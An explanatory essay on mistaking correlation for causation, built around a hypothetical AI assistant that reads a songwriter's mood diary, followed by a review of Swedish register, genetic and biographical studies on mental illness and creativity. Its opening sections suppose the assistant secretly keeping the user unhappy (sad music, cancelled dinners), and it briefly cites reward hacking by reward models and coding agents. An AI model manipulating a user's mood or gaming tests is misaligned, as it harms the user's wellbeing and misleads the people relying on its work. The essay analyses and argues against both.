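# AI assistants that treat correlations in a user's data as causes: the case of suffering and creative work

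## A songwriter's diary, and what happens when an assistant acts on it

A personal agent is an AI assistant that has lasting access to one user's data and accounts and can act without waiting for a request each time. Over months it reads a calendar, messages, sleep records and perhaps a mood diary, and it can find patterns that the user never noticed. Some of those patterns involve the user's own state, such as mood, sleep, stress or solitude. The agent can influence that state as well as report the pattern, because it arranges the user's evenings, picks the music and sorts the messages. Whether this helps depends on whether the state causes the result the user wants or only tends to occur alongside it.

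Suffering and creative work make a good case for studying assistants that treat correlations as causes. Many people believe that unhappiness feeds art, but researchers dispute how true this is, and an assistant that wrongly acted on the belief would make its user miserable without improving their work. The case is realistic because assistants that interpret wearable and mood data are already on sale. This error is much older than AI. Karl Pearson and Udny Yule described it in statistical terms around 1900, as Miguel Hernán and James Robins recount in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024).

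Suppose a songwriter records in a diary every evening whether the day's mood was low and whether the day's writing was good. About half the days are low. After some months, the assistant tallies the entries and finds good writing on 52% of the low-mood days and 28% of the others. The songwriter has asked for help writing more good songs, so the assistant could decide to keep the songwriter's mood low. It might only need to play melancholy music at breakfast, decline a dinner invitation and hold back a cheerful message until bedtime. If low mood caused the entire 24-percentage-point gap, 200 low days would yield 104 days of good writing, compared with 80 from 200 ordinary days.

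### Observing a low mood and causing one

The diary shows directly that 52% of low-mood days had good writing. This share is P(y | x), the probability of good writing (y) given that low mood (x) happened to occur. The plan depends on a different number, the share of days that would have good writing if someone imposed a low mood every day, whatever the mood would otherwise have been. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)).

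*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) defines do(x) as an operation on a model. The model has one equation for each variable, which determines the variable's value from its causes. To represent an intervention on a variable, one replaces its equation with a constant value and leaves every other equation unchanged. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this means erasing the arrows that point into that variable.

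The second number can't be calculated from a tally of past days alone. In Pearl's example, a doctor may know exactly how often a disease and its symptom occur together, but can't tell from those frequencies whether relieving the symptom would cure the disease. Finding out also requires an experiment or an assumption about what causes what. In ecology, *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* similarly requires either experimental evidence or a diagram of all the causal paths, including unobserved common causes.

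The operator changes only the mood, which a real assistant cannot do. If the assistant cancels a dinner, it may lower the mood, but it also adds solitude and three free hours, and any of these could affect the writing. The calculations below leave out the side effects of such actions, which if anything makes the plan look better.

### Version A: mood makes no difference

Suppose that mood has no effect on the writing at all. What drives both is a factor for which the diary has no column: whether the songwriter is deep in a project, an album say, that eats the evenings and wears down the nerves. The causal diagram is short:

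mood ← deep in a project → good writing

The project is active on half of all days. Low mood occurs on 80% of project days and 20% of other days. Good writing occurs on 60% of project days and 20% of other days. Mood doesn't affect either rate of good writing. Over 200 days, these rates give the following counts.

| | Low mood | Other mood |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Deep in a project | 80 days, 48 good | 20 days, 12 good |
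| Not in a project | 20 days, 4 good | 80 days, 16 good |
| All days | 100 days, 52 good | 100 days, 28 good |

The bottom row is the diary. Written as probabilities, it reads:

P(good | low) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

P(good | not low) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28

Low-mood days look more productive because four out of five of them are project days. Among project days, the rate is 60% whether mood was low (48 of 80) or not (12 of 20). Among the other days, it is 20% whether mood was low (4 of 20) or not (16 of 80).

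Now let the assistant set the mood. The arrow from project to mood goes, because the assistant now decides the mood, and the rest of the diagram stays as it was. The songwriter is still deep in a project on half of all days, since a sad playlist does not start an album. Hence

P(good | do(low)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

and the sum for do(not low) is the same, term by term. The assistant that expected 104 good days in 200 gets 80, exactly what the songwriter had before, and the songwriter has been low for all 200 of them.

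The general formulas make plain where the mistake sits. With u for the hidden factor,

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, u) P(u | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, u) P(u)

where the sum runs over the values of u. They differ only in the weights. Observation weights each kind of day by how common it is among the low-mood days, and intervention weights it by how common it is among all days. Statisticians call the use of the lower formula adjustment for u, and it is valid here because the project is the only thing that mood and writing have in common. An extreme case appears in *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026), which includes a machine-checked proof that intervening and observing differ. There the hidden factor fixes both variables completely, so that the outcome occurs every time the supposed cause occurs. Yet forcing the supposed cause to occur leaves the probability of the outcome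 at p, the ordinary frequency of the hidden factor. A diary of that kind would show good writing on 100% of low days and on none of the others, and with a project on half the days the intervention would still deliver 50%.

A longer diary wouldn't help. Hernán and Robins point out that when two things share a common cause, the association between them doesn't equal the causal effect, even in an arbitrarily large population. More entries would make the 52% more precise, but it would still measure an association rather than an effect. This matters particularly for personal agents because they have long records.

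### Version B: low mood does harm

In version A the plan wastes the songwriter's happiness but costs no songs. A small change makes it worse. Keep everything as before, and add an arrow from mood to writing: on every day, project or no project, low mood lowers the chance of good writing by 10 points. Project days now yield good writing 50% of the time in a low mood and 60% otherwise, and the remaining days 10% and 20%. The diary shows

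P(good | low) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

P(good | not low) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28

so low days still look better, by 14 points. Setting the mood gives

P(good | do(low)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

P(good | do(not low)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

and the sign has turned around. In 200 ordinary days this songwriter has 70 good ones. An assistant that trusts the diary expects 84 from a permanently low mood and gets 60. Had it cheered the songwriter up every day, it would have got 80.

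Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, explains why it feels impossible. People read the percentages as effects, and effects obey what Pearl calls the sure-thing theorem. An action that raises the chance of an outcome in every subgroup must raise it in the whole population, and one that lowers it in every subgroup must lower it overall, provided that the action does not change the subgroups' relative sizes. Low mood hurts the writing both on project days and on other days, so it must hurt overall, and a tally that shows otherwise cannot be a tally of effects. The theorem would not apply, however, if an assistant lowered the songwriter's mood by talking them into a new album, because that would change the share of project days.

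The obvious remedy is to add a column for the project and compare low days with other days within each category. In version B this gives the right answer, minus 10 points, but only because the project affects mood there and not the reverse. Imagine another songwriter with an identical diary, whose low moods come first and drive them into projects as a refuge. Mood now affects the writing partly through the project, and adjusting for the project would remove that part of the effect. For this songwriter, do(low) gives 42% and do(not low) gives 28%, so the uncorrected tally is right. Two identical records therefore call for opposite actions. Pearl credits the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick with showing in 1981 that no statistical criterion can determine which table to trust.

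Pearl's back-door criterion uses the causal diagram to decide what to adjust for. Adjusting for a single extra variable is right if the variable is not an effect of the supposed cause and it blocks every path between the supposed cause and effect that has an arrow into the cause. The project meets this test in version B but not in the refuge story. Dates can help decide between the two, since Thursday's mood can't have caused someone to start an album on Monday. But dates are not always enough. Pearl gives a diagram in which the extra variable may come before the supposed cause and adjusting for it is still a mistake, because it is the joint effect of two hidden causes, one tied to the supposed cause and the other to the supposed effect.

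### Confounding, selection, reverse causation and the single person

Hernán and Robins use *confounding* for the bias that arises when the supposed cause and the outcome share a cause, which they call the confounder. In their example, a pedestrian looks up at the sky and other pedestrians look up too, perhaps in imitation, or perhaps because everybody heard the same thunderous noise. In the songwriter's diary, the project is the shared cause of the low mood and the good writing. Hernán and Robins also object to the old habit of calling such associations "spurious" or "illusory". Low days really do have more good writing in them, so someone guessing which days produced the good songs should pick the low ones. But the association is not a reliable guide to what would happen if somebody changed the songwriter's mood.

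*Reverse causation* means that the supposed effect is in fact the cause. Suppose there are no projects, the songwriter writes well on 40% of days regardless of mood, and writing well is exhausting. By evening, when the songwriter fills in the diary, mood is low after 65% of the good writing days and 40% of the others. Over 200 days, 80 are good writing days, and 52 of those end in a low mood, as do 48 of the other 120. The songwriter therefore wrote well on 52 of the 100 low days and 28 of the 100 other days. These are the same percentages as in version A, and lowering the songwriter's mood would again not improve the writing. Hernán and Robins count much of what epidemiologists call reverse causation as a form of confounding. For example, an illness in its early, unnoticed stage keeps people from exercising and later becomes the diagnosed disease, so lack of exercise seems to have caused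 it. The songwriter's equivalent would be a difficult song that lowers mood in the morning and turns out well in the afternoon.

*Selection bias* is a distortion that arises when the things being compared affect which people, days or works enter the data. The data are selected on a common effect of two variables, which statisticians call a collider, whereas confounding comes from a common cause. In Pearl's smallest example, two coins are tossed independently, but anyone who learns that at least one landed tails, and then sees that the left one is heads, knows that the right one is tails. Suppose that a songwriter's mood has no effect on the work and no hidden factor influences both. Of 200 days, 100 are low, and the low days and the other days each include 40 good writing days. On days that are both low and fruitless, the songwriter often cannot face the diary, and half of those 60 days go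 unrecorded. The assistant then sees 40 good days among 70 low ones, or 57%, compared with 40% for the rest.

If the songwriter had skipped half of all low days, whether or not they were fruitful, the diary would still have shown 40%. The bias arises because whether a day gets an entry depends on both mood and writing. An experiment wouldn't remove it, since the same gaps would produce the same 57% even if a coin had decided each day's mood. UC Davis' *Chapter 8* (2026), a set of course notes on the Hernán and Robins textbook, gives a medical example. Folic acid in early pregnancy makes a live birth more likely, and a heart malformation in the fetus makes one less likely. A study limited to live births will therefore find a link between folic acid and malformations, even if the supplement has no effect on them and the researchers assigned it at random. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*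 concludes that controlling for confounding, however carefully, does not by itself make a causal estimate valid.

All these stories concern one person, which is an advantage over most research on mood and creativity, which compares people with each other. A *within-person effect* is what changes for one individual when a state changes. In *Impact of a Momentary Mindfulness Intervention on Rumination*, it is how much more or less of an outcome a person reports on occasions with the intervention than on occasions without it. This effect need not match the difference between people. If an assistant pooled the diaries of a thousand songwriters and found that the gloomier ones wrote better songs, that would not establish how a gloomy day affects any one songwriter's work. *Person, Population, Mechanism* reviews work by Fisher and colleagues, who tested this kind of inference in six samples. Fear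 and avoidance always went together across people, but the correlations within individuals varied widely. One subgroup showed no correlation, and for a small portion of people it was negative, meaning they seemed more likely to approach a situation when they feared it.

Using a single person's diary removes differences between people, such as talent or upbringing, but not differences between that person's days. In version B, the within-person *association* is plus 14 points and the within-person *effect* is minus 10, and only the effect is useful to an assistant trying to change something.

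The assistant cannot tell from the two-column diary which causal story is true. Confounding, reverse causation and a real benefit from low mood can each produce the same 52% and 28%. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* cites a demonstration by McGowan and colleagues that the same regression coefficient can come from confounding, selection or an intermediate step between cause and effect. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models of the kind Pearl uses, observational data do not fully determine the effects of interventions. Two methods can help, though each brings in something the tally lacks. An outside event that affects the writing only by shifting mood (an instrumental variable) can sometimes stand in for an experiment, and an E-value indicates how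 strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away the whole gap.

### Causal Goodhart

AI researchers know the songwriter's problem as a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Usually, someone has a goal that is hard to measure or reach, so they optimise a proxy that has correlated with it in the past. Scott Garrabrant sorted the resulting failures into four kinds. *New paper* summarises them in an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. In causal Goodhart, the correlation between proxy and goal is not causal, so intervening on the proxy may fail to move the goal. This happens if the goal causes the proxy, or if some third thing causes both. The example is a person who wants to be taller, notices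 that height correlates with basketball skill, and takes up basketball.

Version A and the case of the exhausted songwriter both fit this exactly. In Version A, low mood is the proxy and good writing is the goal. Version B goes beyond it because low mood makes the writing worse, and the confounder hides that effect.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, shift the definition somewhat. For them the defining feature is that the intervention itself changes the relationship between proxy and goal, and this can happen to someone who understands the causes perfectly well. (A developer who fills a windy valley with windmills slows the wind that made the valley attractive.) They distinguish three places where the push can land:

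- On the proxy directly, which they call metric manipulation. A teacher who alters the marks makes them useless as a measure of learning and teaches nobody anything. The assistant with the sad playlist is doing the same.
- On an intermediate step between goal and proxy. If good writing lowers the mood by way of tiredness, an assistant that keeps the songwriter up late will get the low mood and no extra songs.
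- On the shared cause. An assistant that helped the version A songwriter to be deep in a project every day would raise good writing to 60%, and mood would then carry no information about the writing at all. The proxy breaks, and the songwriter is better off.

It seems odd to classify that last outcome as a failure, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that the overall result need not be worse. They worry about anyone who keeps relying on the proxy afterwards. For the songwriter's assistant, that outcome points to the only plan so far that works, which is to leave the mood alone and protect the project.

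Language models show the same pattern in cases that don't involve feelings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton imagine a reward model, which scores answers as a stand-in for real quality, that has learned that longer answers tend to be better. If length and quality both come from how informative an answer is, optimising against that score produces longer answers of no higher quality. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives a similar example for coding agents. Careful development produces both correct code and unit tests, so an agent told to add tests can write ones that pass without the care that made tests a sign of correct code.

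Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, so the assistant can avoid it by leaving the songwriter's mood alone and clearing the calendar on days when the songwriter is already low. In version A, the figure for those days is still 52% because the project still affects the mood, so the correlation is good enough for choosing which days to clear.

Choosing by a proxy can also go wrong, in ways that Garrabrant's taxonomy distinguishes. Regressional Goodhart can occur without any mistake about causes, because the correlation is imperfect. The days with the lowest mood scores rank lowest partly because of noise, so the writing from those days will be less exceptional than the scores. Extremal Goodhart occurs outside the range in which the pattern held. For example, a mood lower than any in the diary might be a depression in which the songwriter does not write at all. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats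 this kind as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because the change can be sudden and come with little warning. Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. Here that could well be the songwriter, who has noticed that a low score gets the evening's appointments cancelled and may enter one for that reason.

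## Swedish family registers: common causes of mental illness and creative work

If the songwriter's assistant looked beyond the diary for support, it would soon find research linking writers to mental illness. Most of that research compares people with one another, so the hidden factor can be something a person has for life, such as a genetic predisposition or wealthy parents, rather than something temporary like an album project. Sweden is a good place to look for such factors because every resident has a personal identity number, which lets researchers link hospital records to census answers and to a register of who is related to whom.

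Kyaga, Landén and colleagues (2012), in *Mental illness, suicide and creativity*, used these registers to study 1,173,763 patients. The study covered ten psychiatric disorders and deaths by suicide. The researchers matched each patient and each relative with ten controls of the same sex and birth year. They classed anyone who had reported an artistic or scientific occupation in at least one census as creative. The artistic occupations included designers, photographers, musicians and authors. The scientific ones were university teachers, whose job generally includes research. The researchers used accountants and auditors as a less creative comparison group.

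The results are odds ratios, where 1 means patients and controls are equally likely to hold a creative job. Creative jobs are rare (2% or 3% of the patients' siblings hold one), so a ratio of 1.20 means a roughly 20% higher chance of holding one. The relatives in the table did not have the patient's disorder.

| Disorder | Patients, any creative job | Parents, any creative job | Siblings, any creative job | Patients, authors only |
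| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Bipolar disorder | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 2.21 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.75 | 1.51 | 1.26 | 2.09 |
| Depression | 0.92 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 1.54 |
| Anxiety disorders | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.38 |
| Alcohol abuse | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.47 |

Only bipolar disorder was associated with creative work in general, with an excess of 8% over controls. Patients with depression, the diagnosis closest to the songwriter's low days, were slightly less likely than controls to have a creative job. The ratio for depression was 1.07 for artistic occupations and 0.73 for scientific ones. An earlier study of about 300,000 inpatients by the same group found ratios of 1.35 for bipolar disorder, 0.98 for schizophrenia and 0.94 for depression.

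Authors were the exception, with higher odds of most of the disorders and of suicide, but Danish data make that result look less secure. *The role of bipolar disorder and family wealth in choosing creative occupations* (Biasi, Dahl and Moser, 2024) covers all 2,524,325 people active in Denmark's labour force between 1995 and 2015. People with bipolar disorder were 15% less likely than the population to be writers and 20% less likely to have any creative job. But they were 50% more likely to be musicians or composers, which is the songwriter's trade, an increase from about 6 people in 10,000 to about 9.

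### Why the healthy relatives matter

Suppose that bipolar disorder helped people into creative work and that nothing else connected the two. Siblings without the disorder would then hold creative jobs at the ordinary rate. In Sweden they were about 20% more likely than controls to hold one, and Biasi and colleagues found an excess of 11% in Denmark. Something connected with the family seems to raise their chances without the illness. If it also raises the risk of illness, it will produce a link between illness and creative work even if the illness helps nobody create:

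illness ← family factor → creative work

The pattern is clearest in schizophrenia, where patients' parents and siblings are over-represented in creative jobs while the patients are under-represented. People with bipolar disorder are slightly more likely than the general population to hold creative jobs, but less likely than their own healthy siblings. This resembles version B of the songwriter's diary, where a common cause hid the harm that low mood did. The comparison between patients and relatives is rough because each group has its own controls. Kyaga and colleagues also had to leave out people with no recorded occupation, who made up 47% of the schizophrenia patients and 12% of their controls. This probably introduces selection bias, since illness affects whether someone has a job to record.

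A sibling without a diagnosis may still have mild symptoms. According to the "inverted-U" hypothesis, mild symptoms help creativity and severe ones damage it. As Kyaga and colleagues note, their results are consistent with this, but the same figures would arise if families passed on something unrelated to symptoms, such as a talent for language. The registers contain no data on the siblings' moods that could distinguish these explanations. The ratio for siblings of people with depression is 0.98, so there is little to explain in their case.

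### Comparing siblings with each other

Siblings also allow a more direct test for confounding. If one sister went to art school and the other did not, comparing them removes the effect of whatever they share, including their parents, the family's money and about half of their genetic variation. *Artistic creativity and risk for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and unipolar depression* (MacCabe, Sariaslan and colleagues, 2018) made this comparison in 147,477 Swedish sibling pairs from a population of 4,454,763. People counted as creative if they had studied an artistic subject at university or upper secondary school. Study usually ends years before a first psychiatric admission, so the illness is less likely to have caused the choice to study art.

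In the whole population, people with an artistic education had higher odds of later hospital admission for schizophrenia (odds ratio 1.90), bipolar disorder (1.62) and depression (1.39). The links remained within sibling pairs, though somewhat weaker, and MacCabe and colleagues conclude that family-level factors alone cannot explain them. They also checked two pairings that should show no link. People with an artistic education did not have more diabetes, and law students did not have more of the mental disorders. These results count against a general bias in the registers, but not against a hidden cause specific to art and mental illness.

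The positive result for depression contrasts with the 0.92 for creative jobs, possibly because job records miss many artists, who may appear as self-employed or unemployed.

The link that remains when siblings are compared could still have a common cause, so it isn't evidence that illness helps people create. Siblings differ in the other half of their genetic variation, in their friends and in their early symptoms, and any of these could lead one of them both to attend art school and to be hospitalized. If the link is causal, it may run from art to illness, perhaps through insecure work. An assistant that lowered the songwriter's mood to encourage songwriting would then be producing a side effect of artistic life.

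### Genetic evidence

A polygenic score adds up many common genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a disorder. *Polygenic risk scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder predict creativity* (Power, Steinberg and colleagues, 2015) reports that, in a sample of about 86,000 Icelanders, people who belonged to artistic societies or worked in creative professions had higher scores for both disorders. The same pattern appeared in Dutch and Swedish data. Reverse causation can't explain it, because a career doesn't change the variants a person was born with.

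The effect is very small. Biasi and colleagues say in one passage that such scores explain under 1% of the variation in creative employment, and in another that they explain 1.2%. A genetic link also doesn't show how genes would affect a person's job. Education may be part of the explanation, since *Splitting schizophrenia* reports that the genetic risk schizophrenia shares with bipolar disorder goes with slightly more schooling (a genetic correlation of 0.11). It can't be the whole explanation, because *Creativity's genetic similarity to schizophrenia and bipolar disorder* (Kolliakou, 2016) reports that the Icelandic link persisted regardless of years in education.

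Language ability is another possible common cause. *Genome-wide association study of school grades identifies genetic overlap between language ability, psychopathology and creativity* describes a genetic factor associated with both better language performance and a higher risk of several psychiatric disorders. Among 167,575 American veterans, those in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media jobs scored higher on this factor. In *A comprehensive investigation into the genetic relationship between music engagement and mental health*, polygenic scores for depression and schizophrenia were associated with artistic achievement, and achievement in writing accounted for the association. If language ability connects the genes to the jobs, the connection would appear even if nobody were unhappy.

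Genes might still cause a disorder that then steers people into art. *Is an elevated family-genetic risk for major psychiatric disorders specific to creative occupations?* (2022) tested this in 1,137,354 Swedes in managerial and educated occupations. The researchers estimated each person's genetic risk from the illnesses of relatives as distant as the fifth degree, then accounted for people whose disorder began before they chose an occupation. These earlier disorders explained only a modest part of the link between genetic risk and occupation, mostly for depression and anxiety. Visual artists, actors and authors had raised family risk, but ministers of religion, psychologists, social workers and professors had equal or greater risk. The common cause, whatever it is, does not seem to be specific to creativity.

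In *Genetic associations with educational fields* (November 2025), Cheesman, Anapaz and colleagues analysed genetic data from 463,134 people from Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. Genetic variants associated with abstract fields, such as the arts and social sciences, rather than practical ones were also associated with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, though the genetic correlations were weak (0.16 and 0.12). In a Dutch subsample of 17,705 people, the researchers controlled for the parents' genes to test whether the home environment explained the link between genes and field of study. The result for arts and humanities held, but the subsample was too small to give a clear answer for most fields.

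The genetic evidence on low mood is mixed. The Swedish family-risk study found the highest risks in artists and authors for depression, anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. *A genome-wide association study of occupational creativity and its relations with well-being* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found instead that variants linked to creative occupations were associated with low neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions. But nearly two-thirds of the creative group in that study were managers, so this may be weak evidence about artists.

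### Objections to the register studies

*The mythconception of the mad genius* ridicules Kyaga and colleagues for using job titles to measure creativity, a method that counts writers and graphic designers as creative by definition but overlooks creative engineers in Silicon Valley. Kyaga and colleagues had already defended the measure in their 2012 paper, arguing that it includes professionals who aren't famous and doesn't depend on experts' opinions of who is a genius, as many studies of eminent people do. This defence is fair for comparisons between groups, but the registers contain no information about the quality of anyone's work.

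Kyaga and colleagues also note that people with severe illness may become self-employed artists because they can't keep other jobs, in which case the illness affects their job title and not their talent. They answer that nobody drifts into a university post, which requires passing a series of professional hurdles. That addresses the problem for the healthy siblings of people with bipolar disorder, who were 30% more likely than controls to be university teachers, but not for the patients, who were overrepresented only in artistic jobs (1.21, compared with 0.90 for scientific ones).

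Studies that measure creativity directly have not settled the issue. In *Creativity and transition to bipolar disorder*, a study of 1,105 people, those at high risk of the disorder reported more creative achievements and interests than the others, but did not score significantly higher on the Barron-Welsh Art Scale, a standard creativity test. *The Association Between Schizophrenia Risk Variants and Creativity in Healthy Han Chinese Subjects* reports no link between a polygenic score for schizophrenia and creativity tests. Its sample could reliably detect only effects explaining more than 1.35% of the variation, so it could easily have missed one as small as Iceland's.

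A second objection is that a diagnosis is not the same as suffering. The Swedish patient register covers hospital stays and, from 2001, some visits to specialists, but not visits to general practitioners, so it counts someone who is miserable for years without seeing a specialist as healthy. It also includes people with bipolar disorder who may have been elated for much of their illness. Kyaga and colleagues can show that register diagnoses of bipolar disorder usually agree with medical records, but that doesn't answer the objection, which is probably the most damaging one for an assistant concerned with mood.

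Siblings share a home as well as genes, so the factor that links mental illness and creative work within families could be money or upbringing. In Denmark, people whose parents were in the richest tenth were seven times as likely to have creative jobs as those whose parents were in the poorest tenth. But Biasi and colleagues calculate that parental wealth explains at most 8% of the link between bipolar disorder and creativity.

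Upbringing is harder to rule out. The earlier Swedish study compared half-siblings who shared a mother, and so usually a home, with those who shared a father. It found no consistent difference, but it had too few pairs for a firm answer. *Heritability of Working in a Creative Profession* (Roeling, Willemsen and Boomsma, 2016) offers better evidence from twins. Working in a creative profession correlated at 0.68 between identical twins and 0.40 between fraternal twins. The best-fitting model left out shared environment, although a fuller model attributed 12% of the variation to it. The assistant doesn't need to settle this question, because genes and parental money would both be common causes and a sad playlist would change neither of them.

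### From differences between people to one person's week

When Karolinska Institutet (2012) announced the larger study, Simon Kyaga said that if some features of a patient's illness are beneficial, doctor and patient should agree on what to treat and what losses to accept. The registers can't show whether any particular patient's illness has beneficial features. They don't even show whether people were ill when they did creative work. For example, someone who was a musician in the 1975 census and entered hospital with depression in 1998 counts as both creative and ill.

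The assistant should be even more careful, because it would be acting on a mood and not on a diagnosis. Of two other hypothetical songwriters, the first has low moods on 80% of days and writes well on 50% of those days and 60% of the rest, or 52% of all days. The second has low moods on 20% of days and writes well on 30% of those days and 40% of the rest, or 38% of all days. The gloomier songwriter writes well more often. Even if this difference is causal, because a lifelong melancholy disposition led the first songwriter to start writing at fifteen and to practise more, a low mood still reduces each songwriter's chance of writing well that day by 10 percentage points. An assistant that kept the first songwriter low all week would reduce the share of days of good writing from 52% to 50%, while one that prevented the low moods would raise it to 60%.

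## Biographies of famous artists: who gets into the sample

The Swedish registers cover anyone who reported an artistic job in a census, successful or not. The popular belief in the "mad genius" comes more from much smaller studies of people who were already famous. An assistant that looked for research on songwriters and sadness would soon find the three best-known studies, by the psychiatrists Nancy Andreasen and Arnold Ludwig and the psychologist Kay Redfield Jamison. All three reported high rates of mental illness. But if suffering helps people become famous, studies of famous people will find a lot of it, even if it adds nothing to their work.

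### Andreasen, Jamison and Ludwig

*Creativity and mental illness* (Andreasen, 1987) compared 30 writers from the Iowa Writers' Workshop, a celebrated American writing programme, with 30 non-writers of similar education and IQ. According to *I Bask in Dreams of Suicide* (Kaufman and Baer, 2002), a review of research on poets and mental illness, 24 of the writers had suffered from a mood disorder, compared with 9 of the controls. The writers' close relatives also had more mood disorders and were more creative than the controls' relatives. Andreasen, who made the diagnoses herself, had expected to find a link with schizophrenia. She had taught in Iowa's English department before she studied medicine, and recalls in *A Journey into Chaos* (Andreasen, 2011) that she knew many of the workshop's writers.

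Jamison's *Mood disorders and patterns of creativity in British writers and artists* (1989) covered 47 eminent people and had no control group. Of the 47, 38% said they had been treated for a mood disorder, well above the rate expected in the general population. Jamison also asked when they worked best. According to Kaufman and Baer, those never treated for manic depression tended to be more productive when their mood was better. Among those who had been treated, productivity peaked three or four months before and after mood did. Although these are self-reports, they give an assistant no reason to play sad music to make a user more productive.

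Ludwig's *Creative achievement and psychopathology* (1992) draws on published biographies of 1,005 people in 18 professions, all reviewed in the *New York Times Book Review* between 1960 and 1990. Ludwig compared people in the artistic professions with other famous people, in fields such as business, politics and sport, and found more mental illness among the artists. Poets had some of the highest rates of depression and psychosis. His 1995 book, *The Price of Greatness*, made the results widely known. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in his lecture slides *Creativity and Madness* (2015), cites a study in which 87% of famous poets had experienced some psychopathology, compared with 28% of natural scientists.

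### Schlesinger's criticisms and the replies

Judith Schlesinger, a psychologist and musician, thinks none of this is evidence. Skeptic's *The Persistent Myth of the Mad Genius* summarises her criticisms. Andreasen alone interviewed and judged the 30 people she studied over 15 years, some of whom she knew. She also knew which of them were writers, so a belief that writers are tormented could have influenced which bad months she counted as an illness. She found a different illness from the one she expected, which is somewhat reassuring, but she did expect to find illness.

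The difference in Andreasen's main comparison is statistically significant, although Skeptic reports that she admitted her results were not. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 24 to 9 in fewer than one study in a thousand. The objection to her sampling is stronger, because a significance test can't show whether 30 writers at one workshop resemble writers elsewhere. Andreasen grants that studying only novelists and poets may have biased the results.

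Schlesinger objects that Jamison had no control group and accepted people's word that they had been in treatment. Successful writers may also be readier than most people to seek treatment, or to talk about it. In *The Continuing Adventures of the Mad Musician and the Bipolar Genius*, Schlesinger is harsher about Jamison's 1993 book *Touched with Fire*, which lists 166 supposedly bipolar artists who Schlesinger says are "much too dead to protest". She adds that Ludwig pointed out the shortcomings of his own book, and that researchers' definitions of creativity and madness vary so much that nobody can combine their results into a proof.

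Jamison, in *Great wits and madness*, concedes that studies of eminent people have had small samples and inconsistent criteria for diagnosis and selection, but argues that their results agree with other lines of research. Simonton argues similarly that biographies, psychiatric interviews and personality tests all show more symptoms in distinguished creators, especially artists. This agreement isn't convincing, because the methods share a flaw: they mostly begin with people who have already succeeded. The Swedish registers, which didn't begin that way, showed no excess of depression in creative jobs as a whole, although they did show one among authors.

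Feist, Dostal and Kwan (2021) answer two of the criticisms in *Psychopathology in world-class artistic and scientific creativity*. They gave 199 biographies to raters who did not know whom they were reading about, and included biographies of famous athletes to check whether fame alone goes with mental illness. Dolan (2024) reports the percentages in *New evidence on the ‘mad genius’ theory*.

| | People | Disorder present | Present or probable |
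| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Artists | 104 | nearly 60% | 83% |
| Athletes | 27 | 48% | 59% |
| Scientists | 68 | 35% | 59% |

On the stricter criterion, artists and athletes both had higher rates than scientists, and the gap between artists and athletes could easily be chance because there were only 27 athletes. On the looser criterion, the artists stand out. Apart from anxiety, the athletes' rates did not differ from those of the US population, which suggests that fame by itself is not the explanation. But athletes become famous by winning, and a dramatic private life does not help them win. An artist's reputation depends on critics, editors and biographers, who may well be drawn to drama. The comparison with athletes therefore accounts for fame itself, but not for the possibility that dramatic lives helped make the artists famous.

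### How selection produces the link, and then reverses it

Suffering could improve an artist's chances of entering these samples at several stages. Kaufman and Baer suggest that editors and critics may unconsciously reward poetry that comes out of illness, particularly when the poet is a woman. Hot Air's *The myth of "mad" genius* (2018) notes that people in some periods saw moodiness as a sign of genius, and that Romantic writers sometimes cultivated an air of mania to seem gifted. Biographers may also lose interest in artists without visible troubles. The saxophonist Bud Shank, whom Skeptic quotes, said that two writers had given up on his biography "because they couldn't find anything wrong with me".

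An anecdote can't show how strong this effect is, but even a weak effect would be enough to mislead. Imagine 10,000 artists, of whom 2,000 suffer dramatically. Suffering makes no difference to the work, so 10% of each group produces excellent work. Every artist starts with a 1% chance of becoming famous. Excellent work adds 20 percentage points, and dramatic suffering adds 5.

| | Artists | Chance of fame | Famous artists |
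| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Suffering, excellent work | 200 | 26% | 52 |
| Suffering, ordinary work | 1,800 | 6% | 108 |
| No suffering, excellent work | 800 | 21% | 168 |
| No suffering, ordinary work | 7,200 | 1% | 72 |
| All | 10,000 | 4% | 400 |

Sufferers make up 20% of all artists but 40% of the famous ones (160 of 400). A researcher who compared famous artists with everybody else would conclude that suffering and great art go together.

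Now suppose the researcher looks only at the famous artists and asks whose work is better. Of the 160 who suffered, 52 do excellent work, or 33%. Of the 240 others, 168 do, or 70%. Suffering now seems to make an artist's work worse, although it still has no effect. Famous artists who did not suffer mostly became famous because their work was excellent, while many of those who suffered became famous because of their life story. Suffering and quality both make fame more likely, so looking only at famous artists creates a negative link between them, as in Pearl's example of the two coins.

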